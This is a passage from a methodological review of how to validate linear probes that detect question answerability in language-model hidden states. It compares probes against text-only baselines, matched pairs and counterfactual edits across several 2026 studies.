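Psychologists have the same difficulty with questionnaires. An anxiety scale may sort patients well and still partly measure depression, because many patients have both. Klein takes the standard for probes from psychological measurement theory, citing Cronbach and Meehl (1955) for the idea of construct validity. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, and a single number can't establish it.

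Convergent evidence shows that a score responds to the property it is supposed to measure. For a probe, this evidence comes from changing the target property in the input and observing the score. Discriminant evidence, for which Klein cites Campbell and Fiske (1959), shows that the score does not depend on another property once the target is held fixed. The score may still correlate with that other property. If opinion questions are more often unanswerable than factual ones, even a perfect answerability score will differ between the two groups on average. The score is faulty if it differs between opinion and factual questions that are equally answerable.

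The nuisance sensitivity of a score puts the second requirement into a formula:

$$\frac{\text{average change in } s \text{ when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{average } s \text{ for } T=1 \;-\; \text{average } s \text{ for } T=0}$$

The averages in the denominator come from data in which $T$ and $N$ are uncorrelated. The ratio is 0 for $s_1$ and $a$ (0.8 in the example) for $s_2$. Convergent evidence alone would not have separated the two scores, because a change in $T$ moves both by 1. In Klein's experiments, probes with statistically equivalent AUROC differed by up to several-fold on this measure.

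Researchers who can't edit the inputs can instead take examples with the same value of $T$ and calculate how well the score predicts $N$ among them. The AUROC is 0.5 for $s_1$ and 1 for $s_2$. This is weaker evidence than editing the inputs would give, because the two groups contain different questions. Opinion questions may be longer, for instance, and the probe may respond to length.

Deleting the sentence that contains the answer from the passage should raise the probe's score. Replacing a factual question with an opinion question that the passage also answers should not change it. Both edits can have side effects. The deletion, for example, also shortens the passage and may leave a gap in the argument. A placebo edit, such as deleting a sentence unrelated to the question, shows roughly how much such side effects move the score.

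The method covers only nuisances that a researcher has thought of and can vary. Klein therefore treats a good result as necessary but not sufficient evidence for an interpretation. Whether the model would answer correctly is an especially difficult nuisance for answerability, because no rewording changes it alone and it can vary only among answerable questions.

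## Probes compared with classifiers that see only the text

Researchers can edit or balance only the nuisances they have thought of, but they can use a text-only baseline without identifying the nuisances first. This baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, using the words of the input without the model's hidden states. It will use any cue in the wording that predicts the label. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy gives little reason to think that the model has computed anything about answerability. If the probe does better, some information that predicts the label is easier to extract from the hidden states than from the words, at least for a classifier of that kind.

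### One token as the baseline

Slobodkin and colleagues compared the first probes for answerability with a much weaker baseline, the models' own replies. They trained the probes on the states of Google's Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and Meta's OPT-IML (30 billion). When the prompt did not mention unanswerable questions, probes on the last layer reached an F1 of 75.5 to 90.4 (out of 100) across the three models and three datasets. The replies reached only 5.7 to 46.3, because the models nearly always attempted an answer. The states therefore distinguished many unanswerable questions from answerable ones where the replies did not.

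The baseline was the same kind of probe on the model's embedding layer, and it scored 15.1 to 48.4. Flipping a coin for each question would score about 50 on SQuAD 2.0, 58 on Natural Questions and 45 on MuSiQue, so the baseline picked up little or no information about answerability. This is unsurprising because the embedding layer looks up each token's vector in a table, before any other layer has mixed in information from elsewhere in the text. At the position that Slobodkin and colleagues used, the vector identifies the first token of the model's reply and contains nothing about the question or the passage. The baseline therefore can't distinguish the question about the 1937 whaling treaty from any other question that the model starts to answer with "The".

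Slobodkin and colleagues chose this layer as a baseline because it should not encode answerability. The comparison shows that a probe succeeds only after the model has combined information from different tokens. But the later layers also encode the question's wording, so a probe that only detected the word "never" in SQuAD 2.0 questions could beat this baseline too.

### Word counts on SelfAware and CREPE

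Wagner's baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which applies logistic regression to the counts of the words in the whole question, regardless of their order. He compared it with probes on five chat models from three families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

On SelfAware, Wagner used 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions (120 of each for one model) and scored the probes on half of them. The probes' AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the model. A classifier that used only counts of the words in each question reached 0.87. It was trained on at most a few hundred short questions, so many words in the test questions were rare or absent in its training data. It would probably do better with more data, so 0.87 is best read as a lower bound on how well the wording alone predicts answerability. Wagner concludes that most of the answerability signal on SelfAware is available from the surface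 text, and that the probes' near-perfect scores cannot count as evidence of a clean internal representation.

All CREPE questions come from one forum, and the label marks a false presupposition, so the two classes do not differ in source. On 500 questions of each kind, the bag-of-words classifier's AUROC fell to 0.59. Logistic probes reached 0.69 to 0.73 and difference-of-means probes 0.74 to 0.78, so the probes beat word counts on all five models. With about 250 test questions per class, the usual standard error formula gives each AUROC a margin of roughly 0.05 either way, so the probes' lead is probably real but its size is uncertain.

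The probes' fall from 0.98 to about 0.71 may overstate how much of the SelfAware score came from genre, because the datasets differ in other ways that would also lower a probe's score. Wagner attributes the fall largely to genre, calling most of the separability on SelfAware specific to that benchmark. The drop in the bag-of-words score supports him by showing directly that the two classes in CREPE use more similar words.

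Detecting a false assumption can require more knowledge of the subject than recognising speculation. A model can classify a question about the year 2050 as speculative with little information about its subject. Detecting the error in "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" requires information about how power plants work, which a model with 2 billion parameters may not have. The labels in CREPE are also noisier, since they depend on whether a forum user corrected the questioner. If a tenth of the labels in each class were wrong, even a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only 0.90. The logistic probes also did worse than the differences of means on every model, which suggests that a few hundred questions were too few to fit several thousand weights well. The logistic scores may therefore understate how much information the states contain.

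The probes' lead over word counts also hardly changed. For logistic probes it was 0.10 to 0.12 on SelfAware and 0.10 to 0.14 on CREPE. Such gaps are hard to compare, because a gain of 0.10 removes most of the remaining errors near the top of the scale but about a quarter in the middle. To isolate the effect of genre, a researcher would have to change the genre while keeping the kind of unanswerability the same.

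### Correct answers and the training cutoff

Labels about the model's behaviour can be just as easy to guess from the text. Researchers who want questions that a model will get wrong often ask about events after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If the other questions are about well-known older facts, "the model is right" and "the question is about the time before the cutoff" become nearly the same label. A probe for correctness could then succeed by detecting the year in the question.

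Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a dataset called ConfabQA to break this link. It has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, all of which have answers. 143 ask about well-known older facts, 488 about events after the cutoff, and 153 about obscure older facts, which were probably in the training data but which a small model is likely to miss. For example, when asked one of the obscure questions, who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B confidently named the wrong actor instead of Rod Steiger.

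This model answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about events after the cutoff. The well-known and obscure questions, 296 in total, all predate the cutoff, and the model answered 47% of them correctly. A probe trained only on these 296 questions cannot predict correctness from whether a question falls before or after the cutoff.

Kazei compared the probes with four baselines and counted only the lead over the best of them. The simplest weighs the words and word pairs in the question. The next uses eight numerical features, including the question's length, the year it mentions, and how many capitalised words and digits it has. A further baseline adds the subject area. The most generous one also includes the category, which amounts to a human estimate of how hard the question is. The results for Qwen3-1.7B, as percentages of correct predictions,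 were:

| What the classifier predicts | Questions | Always guessing the commoner label | Best text baseline | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 784 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Right answer, before the cutoff | 296 | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| Right answer, obscure facts | 153 | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 393 | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 |

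The second row shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The probe beats the text baseline by only 3 points, which is less than the variation between rounds of cross-validation, and the text baseline is ahead on the obscure facts. Even this comparison slightly favours the probe, since Kazei takes the best of 29 layers for the probe and the best of only four baselines. If guessing were the only baseline, the probe's 32-point lead would look like strong evidence that the states encode whether the model knows the answer.

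For refusals, probes lead text-only classifiers by 7 to 10 points, about four times the variation between rounds. Kazei attributes this lead to the fact that the model itself produces the refusal. The state just before the first word determines how the reply begins, so it must encode the coming refusal. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. By this argument, answerability is like correctness because it depends on the passage or on available knowledge, and a model that attempts every question need not encode it.

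The probe's lead for correctness was not small for every model. On balanced samples from two other collections of factual questions, a probe on the states of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B beat the best text baseline by 25 points on PopQA and 21 on TriviaQA, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. A lead of a few points can also depend on who grades the answers. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers in the main analysis. When Kazei used stricter grades from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could search the web, the probe's lead over the word-based baseline fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correctness.

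### How strong the text classifier must be

Kazei notes that a general text classifier could probably extract more than hand-made features capture. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning language models as text classifiers. Kirin probed Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model was given short logic puzzles in which it had to judge from some facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be right. Kirin excluded replies that had already stated an answer by that point.

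The text classifiers got the same prompt and the same 48 tokens:

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| Weighted word and character counts | 0.641 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.770 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.552 |

Kirin found that the probe on hidden states clearly beat the classifier based on word and character counts, by 0.118. The difference between the probe and DeBERTa, a language model from Microsoft, was only 0.012, and its 95% interval comfortably included zero. The Qwen classifier is larger than DeBERTa but did barely better than chance, so size is a poor guide to how strong a baseline is.

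Even DeBERTa's result depended on how the replies were labelled. Some replies give more than one final answer, and Kirin at first labelled them by the last. Labelling them by the first changed 77 of 1,745 labels and lowered DeBERTa's AUROC from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly, from 0.758 to 0.777. The original test had only 45 wrong answers, so AUROC can easily swing this much. Supporting the claim that no text classifier matches a probe would require testing several classifiers on much more data.

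The text reveals, among other things, how difficult a puzzle is. Prompt length and the number of reasoning steps the puzzle requires reached an AUROC of 0.686 alone. Kirin therefore also compared pairs of replies to the same question, one right and one wrong, to hold difficulty constant. On a second set of harder puzzles, the probe gave the right reply the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. A classifier using word and character counts did so in 75%, and DeBERTa did so in 72%.

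The probe and the text-only classifiers may all have picked up on how early a reply states its final answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong reply stated its final answer sooner in 78% of cases. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly and 52% of the others. Comparing replies to the same question removed differences between questions, but the replies still differed in how early they gave the answer, and both the text and the hidden states contain that information.

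Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, strengthened their baselines in one respect and then made the test harder. They labeled requests to an AI assistant by what each one requires. One label, close to answerability, is whether the assistant must fetch outside information or can rely on the request and what the model already knows. The other two are whether the information needs processing, such as arithmetic, and whether the request involves changing something, such as making a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right.

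Choo and colleagues trained all the classifiers on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920. Probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests correctly. A classifier using counts of words and word pairs reached 83.3%, and adding short strings of characters raised this to 86.0%. Another used vectors from E5, a model that represents the meaning of a sentence, and reached 84.1%, so the general meaning of a request was no more useful than its words and characters, at least for these labels.

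The harder test has 220 requests with misleading wording. For example, one states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need for live data, but the request contains the answer. The baselines' accuracy fell by 45 to 50 percentage points, to between 36% and 39%, and the probes' accuracy fell by 30 to 34 points, to between 58% and 62%. A classifier that relies more on such cues should lose more accuracy, so the probes seem to depend on them less, though the cues probably caused some of the probes' loss too. The misleading requests may also be harder for reasons unrelated to wording.

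The evidence that probes outperform text-only classifiers is weakest for the label closest to answerability, which is whether a request needs outside information. On the 77 requests that mislead about this need, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 56 times and the best text baseline 50 times. The probe's lead was larger on the 73 requests that mislead about whether something changes, where it was right 71 times and a classifier using word counts was right 58 times.

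A baseline must also get all the text that the model gets. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, tested whether an assistant can tell from a summary of its stored memories that they include something it must not use, such as a plan for a trip that the user has cancelled. They report that the wording of the original questions gave away the labels, so they paired each of 148 questions with three versions of the memory in which, for instance, the trip is still on, has been cancelled, or was never planned. Each question then appears with every label, so any classifier that gets only the question has an AUROC of exactly 0.50.

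This design removes the cues in the question but leaves those in the summary. Mullick and Tüzün tested a simple lookup that measures how similar the question is to the names of outdated entries. With the standard summary, the lookup reached 0.77 and five language models reached 0.76 to 0.85. With a summary that named every kind of outdated entry, the lookup reached 0.88 and the best language model, Anthropic's Opus 5, reached 0.91. Mullick and Tüzün do not consider this lead reliable.

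Their experiment prompts language models rather than probing their hidden states, but the same problem arises with questions about passages. In Slobodkin and colleagues' version of Natural Questions, an unanswerable item pairs a query with the wrong paragraph from the right article. A question-only classifier would miss the poor match between query and paragraph, but a similarity score between the two could detect it, and so could a probe. A fair baseline for that dataset would need to include at least such a score.

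### Subtracting the text baseline

A researcher with a good text classifier would naturally subtract its accuracy from the probe's and treat the remainder as the model's own contribution. Braun examined this subtraction in detail for contamination, in which benchmark items leak into a model's training data.

Braun's two-part control pairs random labels with the strongest classifier that uses surface differences to separate the suspect items from a reference set the model should not have seen. He calls the probe's improvement over this classifier "excess separability", and only this improvement can count as evidence of contamination.

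Braun also requires that, if the model had seen neither set, someone with only the text would do no better than chance at telling which set an item came from. Reference items published after the training cutoff fail this requirement because topics and vocabulary change over time. He cites earlier work in which classifiers that never queried the model separated such sets well.

The subtraction itself was unreliable. In simulations without contamination, a test based on the size of the excess raised false alarms between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on the size of the analyst's control set. Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy varies from layer to layer, compared with a placebo, and ignores the overall size of the excess. On real models, the standard deviation of this corrected measure across random splits was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. Allowing for this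 extra variation raised one result's p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

The method found no contamination, even in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. Either these models have no direction that marks familiar items, or the test is too weak to find it. The gap between an answerability probe and a text classifier is also uncertain, because the results of both are uncertain. A text classifier trained on too little data will make the gap look larger than it is.

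Braun's condition on the data cannot apply to answerability, because the text must predict the label. The words of an item don't determine whether a model trained on it, which depends on the model's history, but they do determine whether a passage answers a question, so any careful reader could sort the items. The ideal baseline for answerability would pick up every superficial cue without understanding the question, but there is no clear boundary between picking up cues and understanding. A classifier based on word counts picks up only superficial cues, while a fine-tuned language model may learn the crowdworkers' habits or learn to check whether the passage contains the answer.

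### Interpreting a lead or a tie

A probe can beat a weak text classifier without reading the target at all. Suppose again that the hidden states contain only whether a question asks for an opinion, and that this agrees with the answerability label in 90% of cases. The probe then has an AUROC of 0.90. Suppose also that a bag-of-words classifier identifies opinion questions and factual questions correctly 80% of the time, because some opinion questions contain no telltale words. It agrees with the answerability label when it is right about the opinion and the opinion matches the label, or when both fail:

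$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

The probe beats word counts by 0.16, about the same lead as Wagner's differences of means have on CREPE, even though this example's states contain nothing about answerability. Beating word counts shows that a probe reads something they miss, which could be the target or a nuisance that takes more than single words to recognise.

A tie between a probe and a strong text classifier is also ambiguous. Both may be detecting the target, or both may be relying on the same nuisance, as the probe and the text classifiers seem to do with haste in Kirin's puzzles. A sufficiently capable text classifier would reach an AUROC of 1 for answerability on clean labels regardless of what the model represents, so its success is not evidence that the model fails to represent answerability. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that the model's states cannot contain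 more information about the question than the text does, and can only make some of it easier to extract.

A more informative test is whether adding the hidden states to the text classifier improves its predictions. On Kirin's second set of puzzles, the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.683. A baseline of token confidence (how probable the model found the words it wrote) and six facts about the question reached 0.681. Together they reached 0.734, which suggests that they get different cases right, although the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109. Such a gain would show that the hidden states add predictive information to that baseline, but not which property is responsible.

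Kirin's earlier analyses compressed 24,576 hidden-state entries and a few surface features together before fitting the classifier. The surface features got almost no weight, 0.011% in one case, and the combined classifier scored just like the hidden-state probe alone. Kirin now compresses only the hidden states and adds the surface features afterwards.

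## Matched questions and edits that change one feature

A text-only baseline measures how well the wording alone predicts the label, but it doesn't show which property the probe reads. Researchers can test this more directly by training and testing a probe on matched pairs, or by rewriting an input to change one feature and checking whether the probe's score changes.

Matching has a simple effect on the difference of means. If each of $n$ unanswerable questions has an answerable partner, the direction is the average difference within a pair:

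$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^{U}-h_i^{A}\big)$$

Here $h_i^U$ and $h_i^A$ are the states for the unanswerable and the answerable question in pair $i$. Shared features, such as the topic of the passage, contribute about equally to both states and largely cancel. Differences that vary inconsistently across pairs average out. But a difference that recurs in most pairs stays in $v$, whether or not it is part of the target property. For example, if the unanswerable question nearly always contains a zero and the answerable one does not, $v$ will partly encode "contains a zero".

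### Pairs from SQuAD 2.0, mathematics and Python

In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) built three sets of 800 pairs. In the first set, both questions in each pair come from SQuAD 2.0 and are about the same paragraph, which answers only one of them.

The passage about the 1937 whaling treaty could supply such a pair. The unanswerable question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and a possible partner is "Which whales did the 1937 treaty protect?" Du and Hu's procedure cuts the passage after 150 words and keeps the pair only if the answer, "right and gray whales", still appears at the exact character position that SQuAD records. The position matters because the same phrase can recur in a sentence that doesn't answer the question. An earlier version of the set used a weaker check that could include such cases. The procedure also takes at most three pairs from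 any Wikipedia article.

Since every passage appears equally often in both classes, a classifier that sees only the passage has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The questions are less well matched. They come from SQuAD's two rounds of writing, so the crowdworkers' frequent use of words such as "never" remains a usable cue. Cutting long passages can add another difference. The cut always keeps the answer to an answerable question, but it may remove the sentence that an unanswerable question is about, making that question less related to its passage. Du and Hu publish no probe score for the SQuAD pairs, which they use mainly to study how steering changes the model's output.

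Du and Hu do report probe scores for the other two sets, in which the unanswerable question breaks a formal rule. The mathematics set has 16 categories of 50 pairs, and the Python set has 8 categories of 100. The two questions in each pair use the same operation, and every prompt begins with "Answer concisely". Du and Hu excluded questions whose answer is merely unknown or very large, so that the rules alone decide the label. They checked the Python labels by running the expressions, apart from those that never finish. They also removed duplicates and compared lengths. Token count predicts the label at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.498 overall and between 0.47 and 0.53 in every category. In an earlier version, these checks missed 16 mislabelled questions about limits and 3 faulty ones about derivatives.

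One of the unanswerable mathematics questions asks for the inverse of the first matrix below. The second matrix would make a suitable partner:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

A matrix has an inverse exactly when its determinant is not zero. The determinants are $2\times2-4\times1=0$ and $2\times3-4\times1=2$, so only the second matrix can be inverted. The prompts differ in one digit, and neither the 2 nor the 3 alone shows whether the question is answerable. But in the pair "84 ÷ 0" and "84 ÷ 7", the zero after the division sign is enough to determine the label.

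### Probe scores by type of rule violation

Du and Hu's probe is a difference of means. They first find the 100 directions along which the answerable training states vary most and remove these from all states. They reason that this variation reflects what answerable prompts have in common, such as topic and sentence structure. Across both sets and eleven chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the AUROC averages 0.939 and ranges from 0.841 to 0.993. Without this removal, the average is 0.907.

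The average hides large differences between categories. Du and Hu give a breakdown for an earlier selection of eight models:

| What is wrong | Example | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of a negative number | √−9 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.970 | 1.000 |
| Undefined trigonometric value | tan(π/2) | 0.674 | 0.870 |
| Inverse of a singular matrix | the first matrix above | 0.552 | 0.958 |
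| Python name that does not exist | `undef + 1` | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| Python list position that does not exist | `[1,2,3][10]` | 0.584 | 0.978 |

The probe is almost perfect on every model, even the smallest, when one or two symbols reveal the problem, but it is close to chance on some models when the model would have to calculate something. Much of the high average may therefore come from cues that a text classifier could also use, and the only text baseline that Du and Hu report is length. The training and test questions also come from the same categories, so a probe could succeed by learning a separate cue for each category.

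The singular matrices are better evidence that some models have computed the rule violation. Three of the eight models reach 0.92 or more on these questions, although the text has no obvious marker of the violation. However, a language model generated the questions, and it may have favoured matrices with a simple pattern, such as small numbers with one row twice the other.

Du and Hu also tested whether the direction tracks difficulty. It separated hard from easy answerable questions with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.96 for separating impossible from answerable questions, so it tracks impossibility much more strongly than difficulty.

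A question can be unanswerable because it requires dividing by zero or because a passage lacks the sentence needed to answer it. These cases require different checks, so a model could represent one and not the other. Du and Hu therefore treat them separately and restrict their main conclusions to mathematics and code.

### Errors planted in a chain of reasoning

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether a probe depends on one kind of edit. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted errors in earlier answers. The two versions in a matched pair have the same problem, steps and next prompt, and differ only in whether the answer to the first step is correct. The target is an error in the context rather than answerability, but the design would suit both.

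A value may be wrong in five ways: it is too large by one, it is ten times too large, it is in the wrong unit, it comes from the wrong operation (such as adding 3 and 3 where the problem requires multiplication), or it comes from taking the wrong part of a percentage. Probes on four models, one of them in two modes, separated clean from corrupted contexts with an AUROC above 0.98. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003.

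In the more demanding test, Goel and colleagues trained each probe on four error types and scored it on the fifth. Every AUROC was above 0.91. It was 1.00 for wrong units and tenfold errors on every model with reported results for those types, and 0.916 to 0.992 for answers that were off by one. A probe that detected only very large numbers would fail on answers that are off by one, so the probes read something that the error types have in common.

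That common property need not be the error itself. The problems take their numbers from fixed lists, so correct answers may take only a limited set of values, and adding one may produce an unusual number. Results from the embedding layer make this plausible. When Goel and colleagues averaged the states over all tokens, a probe on that layer of one model reached about 0.91, even though the average depends only on which tokens occur and how often. A probe on the last token alone scores 0.5 at that layer, because both versions end in the same token, but about 0.4 higher one layer later. The model must have carried some information about the error to that position, but part of that information may be that unusual tokens are present.

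Goel and colleagues also had the models regenerate the corrupted step, which reduced the share of contexts the probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%. The score therefore responds when the target changes, as convergent evidence requires. Among corrupted problems, however, it predicted which errors would spoil the final answer only about as well as chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). This estimate is rough, because an error can only spoil an answer that the model would otherwise get right, and the models solved at most 31% of the clean problems.

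### Labels that coincide with the prompt's format

Matching matters most when each class comes from its own source. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examines whether language models have separate internal states for deduction (deriving what follows from premises), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation). The usual datasets for the three come from different sources. Linear probes separated the three kinds of reasoning perfectly, but their accuracy fell to chance when an analysis removed the effect of format.

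The probe's fall to chance does not by itself refute the claim that the model has distinct states for the three reasoning modes. If every deductive problem comes from one dataset and every inductive one from another, format and reasoning mode are the same variable in the data, and removing one removes the other. The probe would then fall to chance even if the model did have distinct states. The result shows only that such data cannot support the claim. Two other findings count against separate modes. The model's written reasoning matched the supposed mode about as often as chance would predict, and steering had no mode-specific effect. SelfAware has the same weakness as a dataset for answerability.

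A crossed design combines each value of the target with each format, so that the two do not vary together. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses a two-by-two arrangement of datasets, along with rewritten prompts, to study probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The probes mostly responded to the structured format typical of benchmarks and did not generalise across free-form prompts.

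### How the contrast fixes the direction

A probe's direction can depend on the researcher's wording even when the task texts are identical. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, also studied evaluation awareness. He paired each of six ways to announce a test with each of six ways to suggest ordinary use, making 36 contrasts. Each contrast puts the same task texts in both framings, and its direction is the difference between the model's average states under the two.

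Two directions calculated from different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 when they came from the same contrast, while directions from different contrasts had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. All contrasts shared 27% of the variance in the directions, the wording of the test framing accounted for 40%, and the wording of the ordinary framing accounted for 32%. Taking the states from the last token instead of averaging over the prompt gave a similar cosine between contrasts, 0.35. More tasks would not bring the directions from different contrasts closer together, since one task was enough to recover a contrast's direction with a cosine of 0.99.

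The choice of contrast also changed whether the probe's score rose or fell with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between size and score was positive for 21 of the 36 contrasts and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Four models is a small sample, but Noël also found both signs in two other model families.

He also built directions from an earlier study's pairs after swapping the two members of randomly chosen pairs, so that the averaged result no longer stood for "test" or "ordinary use". These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5, above or below, at any layer, so a random direction does not score zero. A bag-of-words classifier also separated the test set easily by wording, with an AUROC of 0.993.

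In Noël's experiment, the classes differ in framing. In most answerability experiments, both classes receive the same instruction, so much of its effect cancels in the difference of means. The closer counterpart to Noël's framing is the method of making questions unanswerable. Swapping the paragraph, deleting the supporting text and asking for a missing detail are different contrasts, and each may produce its own direction. The instruction could still matter if it changes how the model processes unanswerable questions in particular, as the option to reply "unanswerable" might. A researcher could measure both effects by calculating the direction for several methods and several instructions and comparing the directions by cosine similarity.

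### Klein's four settings

Matched pairs control a probe's data, but they don't measure how strongly the trained probe responds to a nuisance. Klein measured that response on texts where he could change only the nuisance, though his probes targeted sentiment and occupation, not answerability.

The first setting uses restaurant reviews from the CEBaB dataset. The target is whether the reviewer liked the service, and the nuisance is whether they liked the food. The second uses short biographies of surgeons and nurses, with occupation as the target and gender as the nuisance. The other two use Amazon product reviews, with negative sentiment as the target. In one, the nuisance is whether the review contains a negation such as "not", and in the other it is whether the writer mentions themselves ("I", "my"). In natural reviews, negations occur in 64% of negative texts and 30% of positive ones,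 while first-person words are about equally common in both.

For each setting, Klein resampled the training data so that target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the texts. He trained on 2,000 texts at a time and repeated this with three samples. He took the states from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B at seven depths and averaged them over the tokens of each text. Using three standard methods (difference of means, logistic regression and partial least squares) in various configurations, he trained 70 probes per model in each setting. A further 35 had the nuisance projected out.

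Crowdworkers had already written edited versions of the restaurant reviews. The language model gpt-oss-120b edited the other texts. It swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies, and replaced phrases in the product reviews, for example "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models then judged each pair without being told which text had been edited. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that it changed the nuisance but not the target, made no other major change in meaning, and did not reduce fluency. For the product reviews, Klein instead used a word list to determine whether the nuisance had changed, and the models also checked that the opinion was equally strong.

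On 529 restaurant pairs with human labels, 94% of the edits the filter accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all edits, but the judges also rejected half of the correct ones. When Klein introduced reversed opinions or changed occupations into accepted edits, both judges accepted the results at most 8% of the time. However, two other language models later labeled 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits faulty.

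Placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms and so changed neither target nor nuisance.

### Measures of what a score follows

Klein reports each probe's AUROC for the target $T$ on data where $T$ and the nuisance $N$ have the same correlation as in the probe's training data. The other measures test how much the probe depends on $N$, which is coded so that $N=1$ usually accompanies $T=1$ in training.

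Leakage is how well the score $s$ predicts the nuisance among texts with the same target value, averaged over the two values:

$$\text{leakage} = \tfrac12\sum_{t\in\{0,1\}}\big|\,\text{AUROC}(s\to N \mid T=t)-0.5\,\big|$$

It is 0 if the score carries no information about the nuisance and 0.5 if it ranks the texts perfectly by it. The conflict score is the AUROC for the target on texts where target and nuisance disagree:

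$$\text{conflict score} = \text{AUROC}(s\to T \mid T\neq N)$$

Ranking accuracy on conflicting pairs falls below 0.5 when the nuisance $N$ outweighs the target $T$ in the probe's score. It can miss a weaker dependence on the nuisance, because a noiseless score $T+aN$ with $a$ below 1 still ranks every conflicting pair correctly. With noise, the dependence shows up as more ranking errors, since the gap between the two groups is $1-a$ instead of 1.

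Klein uses the edits to compute nuisance sensitivity, the ratio defined earlier, which he writes as $\text{CF}_N$. Its denominator, $\Delta_T$, is the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. If an edit changes $N$ from 1 to 0, he reverses the sign of the change in score. Suppose the two target classes have average scores of 2.0 and −1.0, so $\Delta_T$ is 3.0. If rewriting the food sentence in a review moves the "service" score by 1.8 on average, the sensitivity is 0.6. A value of 1 means the nuisance moves the score as far as the target does.

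Positive and negative changes can cancel in this average, so Klein also reports the mean of the absolute changes, $|\text{CF}_N|$. The restaurant reviews also have edits that change the target. Klein calculates the same ratio for these edits and calls it $\text{CF}_T$, which should be close to 1 for a probe that reads the target.

### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivity

The table gives results for Qwen. The last three columns show the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes whose AUROC is within 0.01 of the best, for each level of agreement in the training data.

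| Target and nuisance | Edits accepted | Best AUROC at 90% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 86 of 210 | 0.966 | 0.46 to 0.89 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Occupation, gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.01 to 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.05 |
| Sentiment, negation | 834 of 1,427 | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | 736 of 1,083 | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.03 |

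Klein also applied a stricter standard of equal accuracy, a statistical test that a probe's AUROC is within 0.01 of the best probe's. On the restaurant reviews, nine Qwen probes passed, with sensitivities from 0.54 to 0.83. For some of them, changing the reviewer's opinion of the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the other class. On the biographies, 65 of the 70 probes passed, with sensitivities to gender from 0.09 to 0.42. The placebo edits had a median absolute effect of 0.01 to 0.06. For the restaurant reviews, the comparison with placebo edits is a little unfair, because swapping in a synonym changes the text less than rewriting a sentence about food.

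AUROC did not reliably identify the probes that were less sensitive to the non-target feature. Its rank correlation with that sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and the model. Edits to the target did not help to choose between probes either. On the restaurant reviews, every near-best probe responded to changes in the service sentence, which was the target, with $\text{CF}_T$ between 0.84 and 1.19, while sensitivity to the food sentence ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

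The two Amazon settings suggest that the sensitivity comes from the training sample. First-person words have no natural connection with sentiment, but when Klein made them match sentiment in 90% of the training texts, the typical probe's sensitivity to them was 0.12 to 0.17. Its sensitivity to negation, which does accompany negative reviews, was only 0.05 to 0.06.

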